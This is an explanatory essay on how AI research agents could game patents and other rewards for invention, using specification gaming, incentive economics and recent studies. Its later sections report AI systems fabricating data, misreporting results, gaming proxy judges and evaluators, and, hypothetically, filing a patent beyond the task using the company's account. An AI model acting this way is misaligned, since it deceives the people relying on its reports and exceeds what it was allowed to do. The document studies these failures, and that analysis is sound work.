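# How automated research agents could game patents and other rewards for invention

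## How patents reward invention and how a rule can be gamed

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Governments use patents, along with research grants, tax breaks and prizes, to encourage invention. Journals reward discovery by publishing it, and software companies pay bounties to people who find flaws in their products. Each reward requires a test for who gets it, but the test can only approximate the public's goal of useful new knowledge. Passing such a test used to take skilled people months or years. AI systems can now do a growing share of the work, from proposing ideas to drafting the application, and can repeat it many times at low cost. These systems, or the people who run them, could produce large numbers of inventions that pass the tests but are worth very little.

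### The patent bargain

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the main patent treaties, gives the usual account of patents as a bargain in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The inventor gets exclusive rights to the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date, and in exchange discloses it in enough detail for others in the field to reproduce it. When the patent expires, anyone may use the invention. There is no world patent, so an inventor who wants protection in both Japan and Brazil needs a patent in each.

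A patent is a temporary monopoly that a government grants to encourage invention. Suppose a company spends $30 million finding an electrode coating that makes batteries last longer. A rival takes one of the batteries apart, works out what the coating is and copies it for $2 million. Once both firms sell coated batteries, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of manufacture, and the first company never recovers its $30 million. A company that expects this will not start the research, or will try to keep the recipe secret. The same problem affects inventions generally, because any number of people can use a piece of knowledge at once. A patent stops rivals from selling the invention for some years, so the company can charge higher prices and recover what it spent.

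Those higher prices are also the most obvious drawback of patents. Say the coating costs $1 per battery to apply and the company charges $5. A scooter maker for whom the coating is worth $3 won't buy it. At a price of $1, that buyer would have been $2 better off, but under the patent nobody gets the $2, not even the company. Patents can also hold back later inventors. A laboratory that finds a way to make the coating work in extreme cold may need the company's permission to sell the improvement, and the two may never agree on terms. On the other hand, WIPO argues that patents encourage further invention, because competitors have a reason to look for a different solution and the published description helps them find one. This is an argument about incentives, and the size of the effect probably varies a good deal between industries.

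The public gains from a patent when the invention would not have appeared, or would have appeared much later, without the prospect of one. If three other laboratories were about to find the same coating, buyers pay high prices for years to get it a few months sooner. Patent offices cannot observe what would have happened without the prospect of a patent, so they check each application against a set of legal tests.

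### One application, from filing to challenge

The coating company's lawyers draft a patent application. Most of it is description, with drawings and test results. It ends with the claims, numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell. Nearly all later disputes are about the wording of these claims. The company's chemists made and tested only a layer of zirconium-boron oxide 5 nanometres thick, but claim 1 covers any battery electrode whose particles carry a metal-oxide layer thinner than 100 nanometres. The later claims get steadily narrower, so the company can fall back on them if the broader ones fail.

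The filing date matters because the office compares the invention with the prior art, which is everything made public before that date. In many countries, prior art includes anything disclosed anywhere in the world, in writing or in speech. A talk by the company's own chemist counts against the application, although some countries disregard an inventor's own disclosures during a grace period of 6 to 12 months before filing. Many offices publish applications 18 months after filing, so competitors may be able to read about the coating well before the office decides whether to grant the patent.

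An examiner searches older patents and scientific papers, and finds a 2015 article about electrodes with a 50-nanometre layer of aluminium oxide. Claim 1 lacks novelty because a single earlier document already describes something that falls within it. The company may narrow the claim to anything its original description supports, but it may not add new material. It limits the claim to oxides containing both zirconium and boron, in layers thinner than 20 nanometres.

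Nothing in the 2015 article matches that. The examiner then considers the inventive step, the requirement that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field, which US law calls non-obviousness. An old patent describes zirconium-boron oxide protecting fuel-cell parts from corrosion, so the examiner asks whether a competent battery chemist who had read both documents would have tried it. The company replies with data showing that batteries with its coating keep 90% of their capacity after a thousand charges, compared with 70% for aluminium oxide. It argues that nobody in the field would have predicted the gap, and the examiner accepts this.

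A patent must also explain how to make and use what it claims well enough for a skilled person to do so, a requirement called enablement. If the recipe in the description works at 5 nanometres but fails at 15, the claim covers more than the company has taught anyone to do. Finally, the invention must have a practical use, which is easy to show for a battery coating.

This correspondence can take several rounds over a few years, and the examiner works from documents. Nobody at the office normally coats an electrode or repeats the thousand charges, and the examiner's job does not include finding out whether any battery maker wants the coating.

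After the grant, the company has to pay renewal fees, every year in most countries, or the patent lapses. By then it probably holds several patents on the same coating. An applicant generally has twelve months after the first filing to file abroad and keep the original date. An international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty can initially replace many national filings, though each office still makes its own decision. The company can also file a later application, called a continuation in the United States, that makes new claims based on the original description. All the applications and patents that descend from one original filing form a patent family. A single coating can easily account for a dozen documents in one family, so counting documents can give a much higher total than counting families.

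A granted patent can still be revoked. For example, a rival that finds a 2009 thesis describing a 10-nanometre zirconium-boron layer can use it to challenge the patent in court or, in many countries, at the patent office. But a challenge takes effort, and a weak patent that nobody challenges stays in force for as long as its owner pays the fees.

Like the coating, most patented inventions are improvements to existing products, and breakthroughs are rare, as WIPO notes. WIPO also lists reasons for holding patents that have little to do with selling the invention. A portfolio strengthens a company's bargaining position when it negotiates for other firms' technology, and investors may see it as a sign of expertise. A company can get both benefits from a patent on the coating without ever using the coating in a battery.

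### Specification gaming

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for meeting the literal terms of a rule or reward while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 examples from AI systems. In one of the best known, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is easier than stacking.

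Height was a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what the researchers wanted. They could have added conditions, for instance that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss such a condition. They blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was designed to do. The arm did not need to understand that it was cheating.

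They also observe that a small flaw in a reward may do no harm while the algorithm is too weak to find it, but can matter a great deal once a stronger algorithm searches the same space. A rule that has worked for years may therefore have worked only because nobody looked hard for a way around it. Having a person do the scoring does not remove the problem. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

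Some surprising solutions are what the designer hoped for. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that surprised experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, but say they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. If we treat a patent as a proxy for invention, we can expect the same difficulty in separating clever patent strategies from abusive ones.

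Economists had noticed a similar problem long before. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### What research agents are and what they can do

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as proposing, testing and writing up ideas. Many systems called "AI for science" do less than this. A chemist might ask an assistant for every paper on oxide coatings, then decide what to do with the list. An agent that works only on computers might propose five hundred coatings, simulate how each one holds up, discard most of them and write reports on the rest before anyone has made any of them. A system that runs a laboratory can also mix the compounds, coat the electrodes, charge and discharge the cells, and choose the next batch from the results.

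These distinctions follow *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), which also separates laboratories that only optimise towards a set goal from systems that form and revise hypotheses. King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system chooses and runs its own experiments within a question that people have set. At level 5, it would also choose the important questions. The scale deliberately leaves out quality, and King notes that a level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work.

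King writes that no existing system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. That view carries some weight because King is an enthusiast who led the building of two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve. King also judges that the insights of The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that goes from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript, are largely incremental and stay close to the code it starts from.

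Laboratory systems have advanced since then. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), a news release from the Swedish university where King is a professor, describes an updated Eve with large language models and automated reasoning. In work on baker's yeast, it identified open biological questions, proposed experiments and evaluated the results. Zhang's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a Google agent that designs molecules, tests them on a liquid-handling robot and revises its plan. In one screen involving the protein myoglobin, the agent at first scored a molecule as an improvement. Control experiments then showed that the molecule did not recognise its target, and the agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the controls, the false result would have looked like a discovery. Google calls the system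 a research prototype, and scientists still check its plans and supervise the robot. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) reports that robots and AI already run experiments around the clock in fields including battery chemistry, though its title suggests that graduate students still have to fix them.

Agents confined to computers are improving fastest where a machine can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer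 tasks and found that the models are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure. Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same report says METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's assessment, but it does indicate improvement.

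Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the standards the group sets for its employees. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

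For patents, the most telling weakness of automated research agents may be in judging novelty. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites recent case studies in which automated research systems and general coding agents were unreliable at judging whether their own ideas were new. Agents with this weakness will send examiners many inventions that somebody has already made. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former company lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted applications to human ones. These are conference remarks, not a published trial, but if they are roughly right, examiners can no longer infer much about the care that went into the research from the quality of the drafting. In the United States and Europe, the inventor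 named on an application must still be human.

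## When gaming the patent system counts as specification gaming

Patent applicants can exploit the legal tests much as the robot arm exploited its height reward. The case for expecting research agents to cause trouble here rests on five premises:

1. The legal tests for a patent are proxies for an invention's value to society.
2. Some applications pass the tests and add little of value.
3. Until recently, finding and writing such applications took so much skilled labour that few people bothered.
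4. Research agents make that labour much cheaper.
5. Patent offices, courts and legislatures adapt more slowly than applicants do.

If all five premises are true, applicants will file many more low-value applications, and patent offices will keep granting a good share of them for years. That would be specification gaming, with patent law as the reward function and applicants as the learning algorithm. Premises 1 to 3 describe the patent system as it has long been, while 4 and 5 are partly predictions.

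### Earlier work on rewards that miss their purpose

Most of this argument is older than research agents. In a 1975 essay, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but promote professors mainly for research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do it. Patent law arguably has two such goals, which are to give inventors control over their ideas and to get those ideas into general use. A patent reward that looks badly aimed at one goal may be a tolerable compromise between the two.

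Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort t among several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy measurements of the results, x = μ(t) + ε, and pays a wage of α·x + β, where α sets the rate of pay for each measured result. The worker therefore chooses t to maximize α·μ(t) − C(t), which does not include the employer's benefit, B(t). If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. For instance, if a factory pays by the piece and quality is hard to measure, workers may produce more goods of lower quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the employer's best choice even when output can be measured well. The case for paying by results on one task weakens as the tasks competing with it for effort become harder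 to measure.

A patent resembles a piece rate because the patent office has no measure of how much an invention matters. In the model, the unmeasured task suffers because the worker's attention is limited, but a company with research agents could produce several hundred thin applications without taking any time from its best research. The attention in short supply would instead be that of examiners, and of competitors who have to read the resulting patents. Since the company doesn't pay for most of that attention, it has little reason to use less of it.

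*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connected this literature to AI. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. In practice nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

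They then ask why incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and does not mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and a worker who broke it would lose money, reputation or peace of mind. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Patent applicants also work under unwritten terms. An attorney who could get a client forty trivial patents might decline, to keep a good name with examiners or out of a sense of what the patent system is for. A research agent trained only to obtain grants has no such reason to hold back unless its developers supply one.

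*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) extended the idea to every system of rules. Schneier, a computer security specialist, defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. The tax code, for example, is a set of rules for calculating tax from a year's finances. Like software, it has bugs, and tax attorneys and accountants search it line by line for ones their clients can use. Schneier calls AI hacking a generalisation of specification gaming and argues that, until now, finding a hack has taken human expertise, time, creativity and luck, and that human hackers have also worried about reputation and punishment. Society's defences developed to deal with hackers working at a human pace. Premises 3 to 5 apply this reasoning to patents.

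Schneier was mostly guessing about what AI would do, and some evidence has appeared since. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner gave models tasks in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Every model exploited flaws in the specification at non-negligible rates in most of the settings, and using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in regulated settings can lead models from hacking rewards to hacking regulations. In the simulated legal proceedings of *LegalSim* (2025), agents could find legal but harmful strategies, such as using gaps in procedure to impose costs and delay on an opponent. This evidence comes from training and test environments, and it supports the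 general tendency better than it supports any forecast about patent offices.

### Whether the legal tests miss what matters

A patent grant is only part of the reward, because the owner's income also depends on demand for the invention. A patent on a battery coating nobody wants earns nothing, and a patent on a popular one earns a lot. A prize committee that overrates an invention, by contrast, has already paid for it. A defender of patents can therefore object to premise 1 that the law needs no measure of social value because the market supplies one. This is a good objection, but a patent's income can differ from the invention's social value. A manufacturer may pay $20,000 for a licence under a doubtful patent because a lawsuit to revoke it would cost more. A patent on a coating that every battery maker was about to adopt anyway can also be very lucrative, because they all need the coating.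 The inventive step requirement is supposed to prevent that kind of patent, so how closely income matches social value depends heavily on how accurately examiners apply it.

William Matcham and Mark Schankerman have tried to measure how well examiners screen patent applications. According to *How well does patent screening work?*, a podcast episode about their research, they used language-processing software to compare the claims in around a million applications with the hundred million earlier claims, going back to 1976. They found that 81% of claims fell below the threshold for patentability when first filed. Examiners then negotiate that figure down round by round, and the episode's summary rates their work as pretty good. About a third of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim, so the office also turns away inventions that deserve protection, and a stricter test would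 probably turn away more. The software judged claims by their similarity to earlier ones, which is a reasonable method but also a proxy, and an AI system that is good at unusual wording might do well on it.

One objection to premise 2 is that applications that add little are also harmless, because most patents earn their owners little or nothing and so give no one much reason to game the system for more of them. But an applicant usually files before knowing which patents will make money, and a few successes can cover the cost of the rest. A patent with no value alone can also be useful as part of a collection. *Patenting Elasticities* cites research showing that large companies in particular get the most value from patents when they hold them in large portfolios, and other research suggesting that some firms file simply because it is the norm in their industry. The objection does show that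 the gain from each extra patent is usually small, so whether gaming the system is worthwhile depends on what an application costs.

### How a lower cost changes the number of filings

A company that cares only about money should file an application when

p × b > c

where p is the chance of a grant, b is what the patent would be worth to the company, and c is what the company must spend to turn the idea into an application and see it through the office. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest value worth filing for, c/p.

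Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has 1,000 candidate ideas, each with a 60% chance of a grant. Their private values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $5,000, so many are worth a little, a few are worth a lot, and the share worth more than x dollars is e^(−x/5,000). If an application costs $10,000, the company files only for ideas worth more than $10,000 / 0.6, or about $16,667. About 3.6% of the ideas meet that threshold, so the company files about 36 applications. If the cost falls to $1,000, the threshold falls to about $1,667 and the company files about 717. Suppose each application takes an examiner 20 hours.

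| Cost of an application | Chance of a grant | Smallest value worth filing for | Applications filed | Examiner hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 60% | $16,667 | 36 | 720 |
| $1,000 | 60% | $1,667 | 717 | 14,340 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 | 135 | 2,700 |

When the cost per application falls by a factor of ten, the examiners' work rises by a factor of about twenty. The example understates the possible increase because it keeps the number of ideas fixed, and a research agent could produce more ideas too. With 10,000 ideas at $1,000 per application, the company would file about 7,165 applications.

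Most patents earn nothing, so suppose 900 of the 1,000 ideas are worthless and the other 100 have the same spread of values as before. A company that can tell the ideas apart files about 4 applications at the higher cost and 72 at the lower one. Both numbers are a tenth of what they were, but the increase is still about twentyfold. A company that cannot tell the ideas apart has to go by their average value of $500, so it expects $300 from each application and files nothing at either cost. If the cost drops below $300, it should file all 1,000. Applicants with poor judgment may therefore respond very little to falling costs until the cost drops below what they expect from an average application, and then file many at once.

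Premise 3, that people did not do this before because of the labour involved, is too simple. Patent offices also charge fees, and a large company could always have hired more attorneys if the patents had been worth it. The filing rule treats all costs alike. If $800 of a $10,000 application goes to the office in fees, AI can reduce only the other $9,200, and the fee becomes the main thing holding applicants back.

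One objection to premise 4 is that experiments are still expensive, even if an agent can propose them cheaply. Medicines are the clearest example. *Patents after the Invention Machine* (de Rassenfosse, 2026) notes that the path from a concept to a commercial product remains very costly in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. This limits the number of products AI will bring to market more than it limits the number of applications, because examiners work from documents and much of the expensive work comes after filing. A company can file first, wait to see which ideas look promising, and pay to develop only those. The later costs lower b, because the company expects to pay some of them, but they do not add to c. The cost of an application will probably fall furthest for ideas that need little physical testing before filing, such as software methods.

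Current research agents judge novelty poorly, which matters more here because it lowers the chance of a grant. In the last row of the table, the cost is just as low but the chance of a grant is 10%, and the company files 135 applications instead of 717. That is still almost four times as many as before costs fell, but only about 14 will succeed. Poor applications like these do harm mainly by using up examiners' time.

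### Whether patent offices can keep up

Patent offices can use AI too. If software does most of the searching and an examiner needs 5 hours per application instead of 20, the 717 applications take 3,585 hours. That is still about five times the original 720 hours, and the office would have to spend only roughly one hour per application to return to that total. Better searching would also lower the chance of a grant for unoriginal ideas, so fewer would be worth filing. Schneier similarly argues that the tools that find loopholes in existing tax law can also find them in a bill before anyone votes on it. He expects defenders to win in the end, after a dangerous transition in which the old laws are still in force.

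This is the best objection to premise 5, and for unoriginal applications it may well be right. Applications that are new but trivial are harder to deal with, because there is no earlier version for a faster search to find. To refuse them, a patent office needs a stricter standard for the inventive step, which usually has to come from a court or legislature. Taxes again show the difference in speed. After a 2017 US law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, some people planned to pay their 2018 property taxes early. The tax authority ruled on the scheme before the end of 2017. When the flaw is in the law itself, fixing it can take years, partly because it is often unclear who should do it.

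Changing patent law slowly has merits. Its basic features have barely changed since Venice passed its patent statute in 1474, even through two industrial revolutions. A legislature that rewrote the inventive-step requirement in response to a few months of odd filings could easily make things worse. But patents last for up to 20 years, so mistakes made during even a short transition would affect the public for a long time.

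### Why more filings may do no harm

A rise from 36 applications to 717 does not prove that anybody is worse off, because cheaper research also makes it worthwhile to pursue good inventions that used to cost too much. A hinge that helps a few hundred wheelchair users might be worth $4,000 to its inventor, so at $10,000 per application it gets no patent and perhaps never reaches a manufacturer. Some of the 681 extra applications could be for inventions like this.

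To find out whether the public gains, we need two more quantities. Let s be the benefit to everyone, including the owner, from an invention that would not have appeared without the patent. Let h be the harm the patent does to others, for instance through legal disputes, or through prices that put off buyers. Suppose an examiner's hour costs $100, so each application uses $2,000 of the office's time and $1,000 of the company's money. If we ignore fees and any benefit from failed applications, the expected gain to society from one more application is

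0.6 × (s − h) − $3,000

If s is $12,000 and h is $2,000, society gains $3,000 per application, or about $2 million from all 681. If s is $1,000 and h is $4,000, society loses $4,800 per application, or about $3.3 million in total. These figures are also invented. The office would receive 717 applications in either case.

We cannot tell which case we are in from the company's own income, b, because part of it may be money that other firms pay to avoid a lawsuit. And s is zero for an invention that would have appeared anyway, however good it is. De Rassenfosse regards such inventions as the main problem. In his view, AI matters economically because it drastically lowers the cost of producing one more candidate invention, and the debate over whether a machine can be an inventor misses this. When ideas cost little to produce, many would appear without any patent, and a patent on one of those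 is a windfall. He wants policymakers to ask whether patents should reward AI-generated inventions at all, and how to keep the incentive in industries where bringing a product to market is still expensive.

A windfall differs from gaming because the applicant may be entirely honest and the invention excellent, so a country could stop every abusive filing and still have windfalls.

The harm from each patent may also grow with the number of others around it. A rival that wants to sell one battery can easily check three patents, but if there are 400 in the same narrow area, it has to check them all and may need several licences. In August 2026 King warned that a capable enough system could generate and screen very large numbers of potentially patentable molecules, materials and processes. Wealthy organisations might use it to build dense patent portfolios covering "broad regions of technological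 possibility", which could obstruct the science that patents were meant to encourage. This is a prediction, and King names no organisation that has done it.

### Fraud, honest bulk invention and rent-seeking

Three other practices can look like gaming.

Gaming differs from fraud in that it stays within the rules. If the coating company made up its battery data, it would be committing fraud by lying to the patent office. Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example of each from education. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill the skills on the test, which would be gaming. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test, which was fraud. The difference matters because penalties for breaking rules don't apply to people who follow them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026)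 considers Schneier's imagined AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally" and concludes that a sanctions-based approach would surely fail to deal with it.

The requirement for a human inventor creates a hard case. King expects that some organisations may credit employees with broad inventive contributions to patent inventions that a machine largely produced. Suppose an agent lists 500 coatings, and a chemist picks number 212 and signs as the inventor. The signature may be honest if the chemist saw something in number 212 that the agent had missed, but it may be false if the chemist just took the agent's top-ranked item. Under US guidance from 2025, examiners should look at the human contribution, but the two applications could be identical on paper, so examiners would need a record of who did what to tell them apart.

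Honest bulk invention means producing many inventions that people can use. In *Can We Automate Eureka Moments?*, Laursen describes a session with Iprova, a company whose software suggests inventions for people to refine. The software proposed combining a new kind of microphone with two programs that recognise speakers by their speech patterns. In a later email, Laursen's contact called this a fairly obvious invention and said they had not used the tool to its full capability. Normally, Iprova's inventors would repeat the search, scan related patents and check in with their clients. To get something less obvious, they might have the software look for connections between more distant fields. An imaginative engineer searches in much the same way, but so would someone who wanted only to pass the test for an inventive step and had no interest in the product. Checking with clients makes the procedure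 look honest because it gives some sign that somebody wants the result. An agent that skipped the client check but kept the other steps would be much closer to gaming.

Rent-seeking is spending effort to get a larger share of existing wealth without adding to it. A drug company that lobbies for longer patent terms is rent-seeking, but it is trying to change the rules rather than pass a test under the existing ones. Schneier makes the same distinction for taxes. He says lobbyists who get a special exemption into a bill are hacking the legislative process, not the tax code.

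A defensive portfolio is harder to classify. Suppose a phone maker patents 300 small variations it will never use, because its rival holds just as many and might sue. The applications satisfy the law and probably add little, which sounds like gaming. But legislatures and patent offices have known about such portfolios for decades, and WIPO openly lists bargaining strength among the benefits of holding patents, so it is difficult to call the practice unanticipated. Cheaper applications make the problem worse, whether or not it counts as gaming. If research agents let both phone makers go from 300 patents to 3,000, neither gains bargaining power over the other, and a small company that wants to make phones has to read 6,000 patents instead of 600.

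## Whether the owner, the agent or its training does the gaming

A company that uses a research agent may be gaming the patent system, but the agent may also be gaming the measure of success its developer trained it on. Such a measure can reward the wrong behavior. For example, a simulated robot arm that was rewarded for raising the bottom face of a Lego block learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it on another. We need to know whether the company's gaming or the agent's led to a worthless patent, because a remedy for one may not fix the other.

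### Three origins of one worthless patent

Suppose the coating company applies for a patent on its zirconium-boron oxide layer with 0.5% hafnium added. The hafnium makes the coating more expensive without improving the battery. But the application is truthful, the coating works, no earlier document describes the mixture, and the examiner finds nothing that would have led a battery chemist to try it, so the office grants the patent.

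The company that owns the agent may have ordered the gaming. For example, a manager who wants to crowd out a rival might tell the agent to draft an application for every variant the patent office is likely to accept. An agent that does so is serving the company faithfully, and the conflict is between the company's interest and the public's.

The fault may instead lie in training. Suppose the manager asks for improvements that would sell, but the developer trained the agent to score well on a proxy, another program's estimate of the chance that a patent will be granted. That program gives the hafnium variant a 90% chance, but gives only 40% to a much better coating that resembles those in several older patents. The agent hands over the hafnium variant, and the company pays for a patent it has no use for.

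Or the agent may have acted on its own initiative. The manager asks only for a summary of last month's battery tests, but the agent, which has access to the company's filing account, also files the hafnium application. It might do this if it had come to pursue patents, or something patents help it get, as a goal of its own. That goal would presumably also come from training, but the agent would be pursuing it outside the task.

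The application could be word for word the same in each case, so an examiner can't tell the cases apart. An investigator with access to the agent could change one thing at a time to find the cause. If the agent no longer seeks the hafnium patent when the manager gives it a different order, the order was at least part of the cause. If the order stays the same and the agent no longer seeks the patent after the developer replaces the grant predictor, the training was at least part of the cause.

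### An agent that follows orders

When the owner orders the gaming, the agent only has to obey, and companies have long given human attorneys similar orders. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) show how little such an order needs to contain. At Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, they told AI systems to turn a technical report into a complete patent package with 20 claims and to include "embodiment expansion", which means describing versions of the invention that are not in the report. A draft took about 5 minutes in the quickest chat setting and about 41 minutes with the slowest agent. They did not ask the systems whether the invention deserved a patent, a decision they leave to people. They used real technical work and did not test whether an agent would refuse a pointless application, but the manager who wants the hafnium patent could use the same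 prompt.

Sometimes the order and the training both contribute to the gaming. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven AI models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one task, a file of machine sensor readings had column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the file. Human annotators found outright misconduct in 15.6% of the 231 runs, and some problem with the work in 34.2%.

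Yang and colleagues then removed the instructions that pressed the agent to finish. The models made up data just as often as before but disclosed it more often, so undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The pressure therefore seems to explain most of the concealment, while the tendency to fill gaps with made-up data probably comes from training.

### An agent trained or selected to please a judge

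A patent office can take years to decide, which is too slow for training an agent by trial and error. A developer would need a faster substitute, such as a program that predicts grants or an AI judge that scores drafts. A predictor could be trained on an existing collection of US applications labelled with the office's decisions. *AutoPatent* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2024) took its examples from that collection. Its drafting system also has an AI "examiner" that reviews each part of the description, and another program rewrites the part until the "examiner" passes it.

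Koike-Akino and colleagues tested how well an AI judge can guide this kind of rewriting. They collected more than a hundred drafts based on ten scientific reports, and a separate AI judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities. The drafting system then revised its work on nine inventions over several rounds. In the quickest setting, scores rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the system saw the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it was only told to improve the draft. In a slower setting, they rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report and to 6.73 without it. Seeing the report therefore accounted for about 30% of the gain in the quickest setting and about half in the slower one. That part of the gain may be real improvement from good advice, or it may come from fitting the judge's preferences.

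A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the drafts to check the judge's scores. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality | Correlation between judge and attorney | Average amount by which the judge scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to an examiner's objections | 0.04 | 1.58 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | 0.06 |
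| Disclosure | 0.62 | 3.41 |
| Figures | 0.83 | 2.61 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 1.85 |

The judge was good at recognising the drafts with better figures but almost useless at recognising those the attorney expected to survive examination. Most AI setups also outscored an experienced human drafter, particularly on disclosure and figures, the two qualities where the judge's scores exceeded the attorney's by the most.

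These correlations matter more as drafts get cheaper. Say a company has an agent write 100 drafts and files the one with the highest score. If the scores and the real quality both follow normal distributions with correlation r, the chosen draft's expected quality is about

2.5 × r

standard deviations above average, where 2.5 is the expected height of the best of 100 scores. With r at 0.72, the company gains 1.8 standard deviations of real quality. With r at 0.10, it gains only 0.25, although the winning score looks just as impressive.

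The correlation of 0.10 is a rough estimate, because with 22 drafts the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. One attorney's opinion is also only a proxy for what an examiner would decide. The judge and the attorney differed by only a third of a point on average over claim strength, so the claims may have been too similar to rank. The experiment involved revising drafts, not retraining the agent, so it shows how a system could learn to satisfy a judge but not that one has learned to produce worthless patents. None of the five qualities covers whether the public needs the invention.

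AI systems that write scientific papers provide more direct evidence. Machine learning researchers set aside some test data to check a finished method. Anyone who tries many methods on the test data and reports the best one will tend to report one whose score was partly luck. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two systems sets of five candidate experiments and recorded which one each system chose to take forward. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that candidate before the change, but afterwards it did so in 49% of 200 trials. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%.

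Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist v2 sometimes swapped the supplied data for a smaller or invented set, and did not always disclose this in its papers. In three such runs, it reported 100% accuracy on tasks where the researchers had mislabelled so much of the data that an honest method could be expected to reach 70% or 80% at best. The researchers did not find that the systems they tested looked at test data during training or deliberately picked flattering metrics.

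AI reviewers can be easy to satisfy. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which they accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, depending on the setup, and another in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a test called ResearchArena. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers who could also inspect the underlying work found those scores too optimistic.

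Estimates of how often agents misreport their work vary widely. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of eleven respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. Two projects are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that instructions and internal checks can help a great deal.

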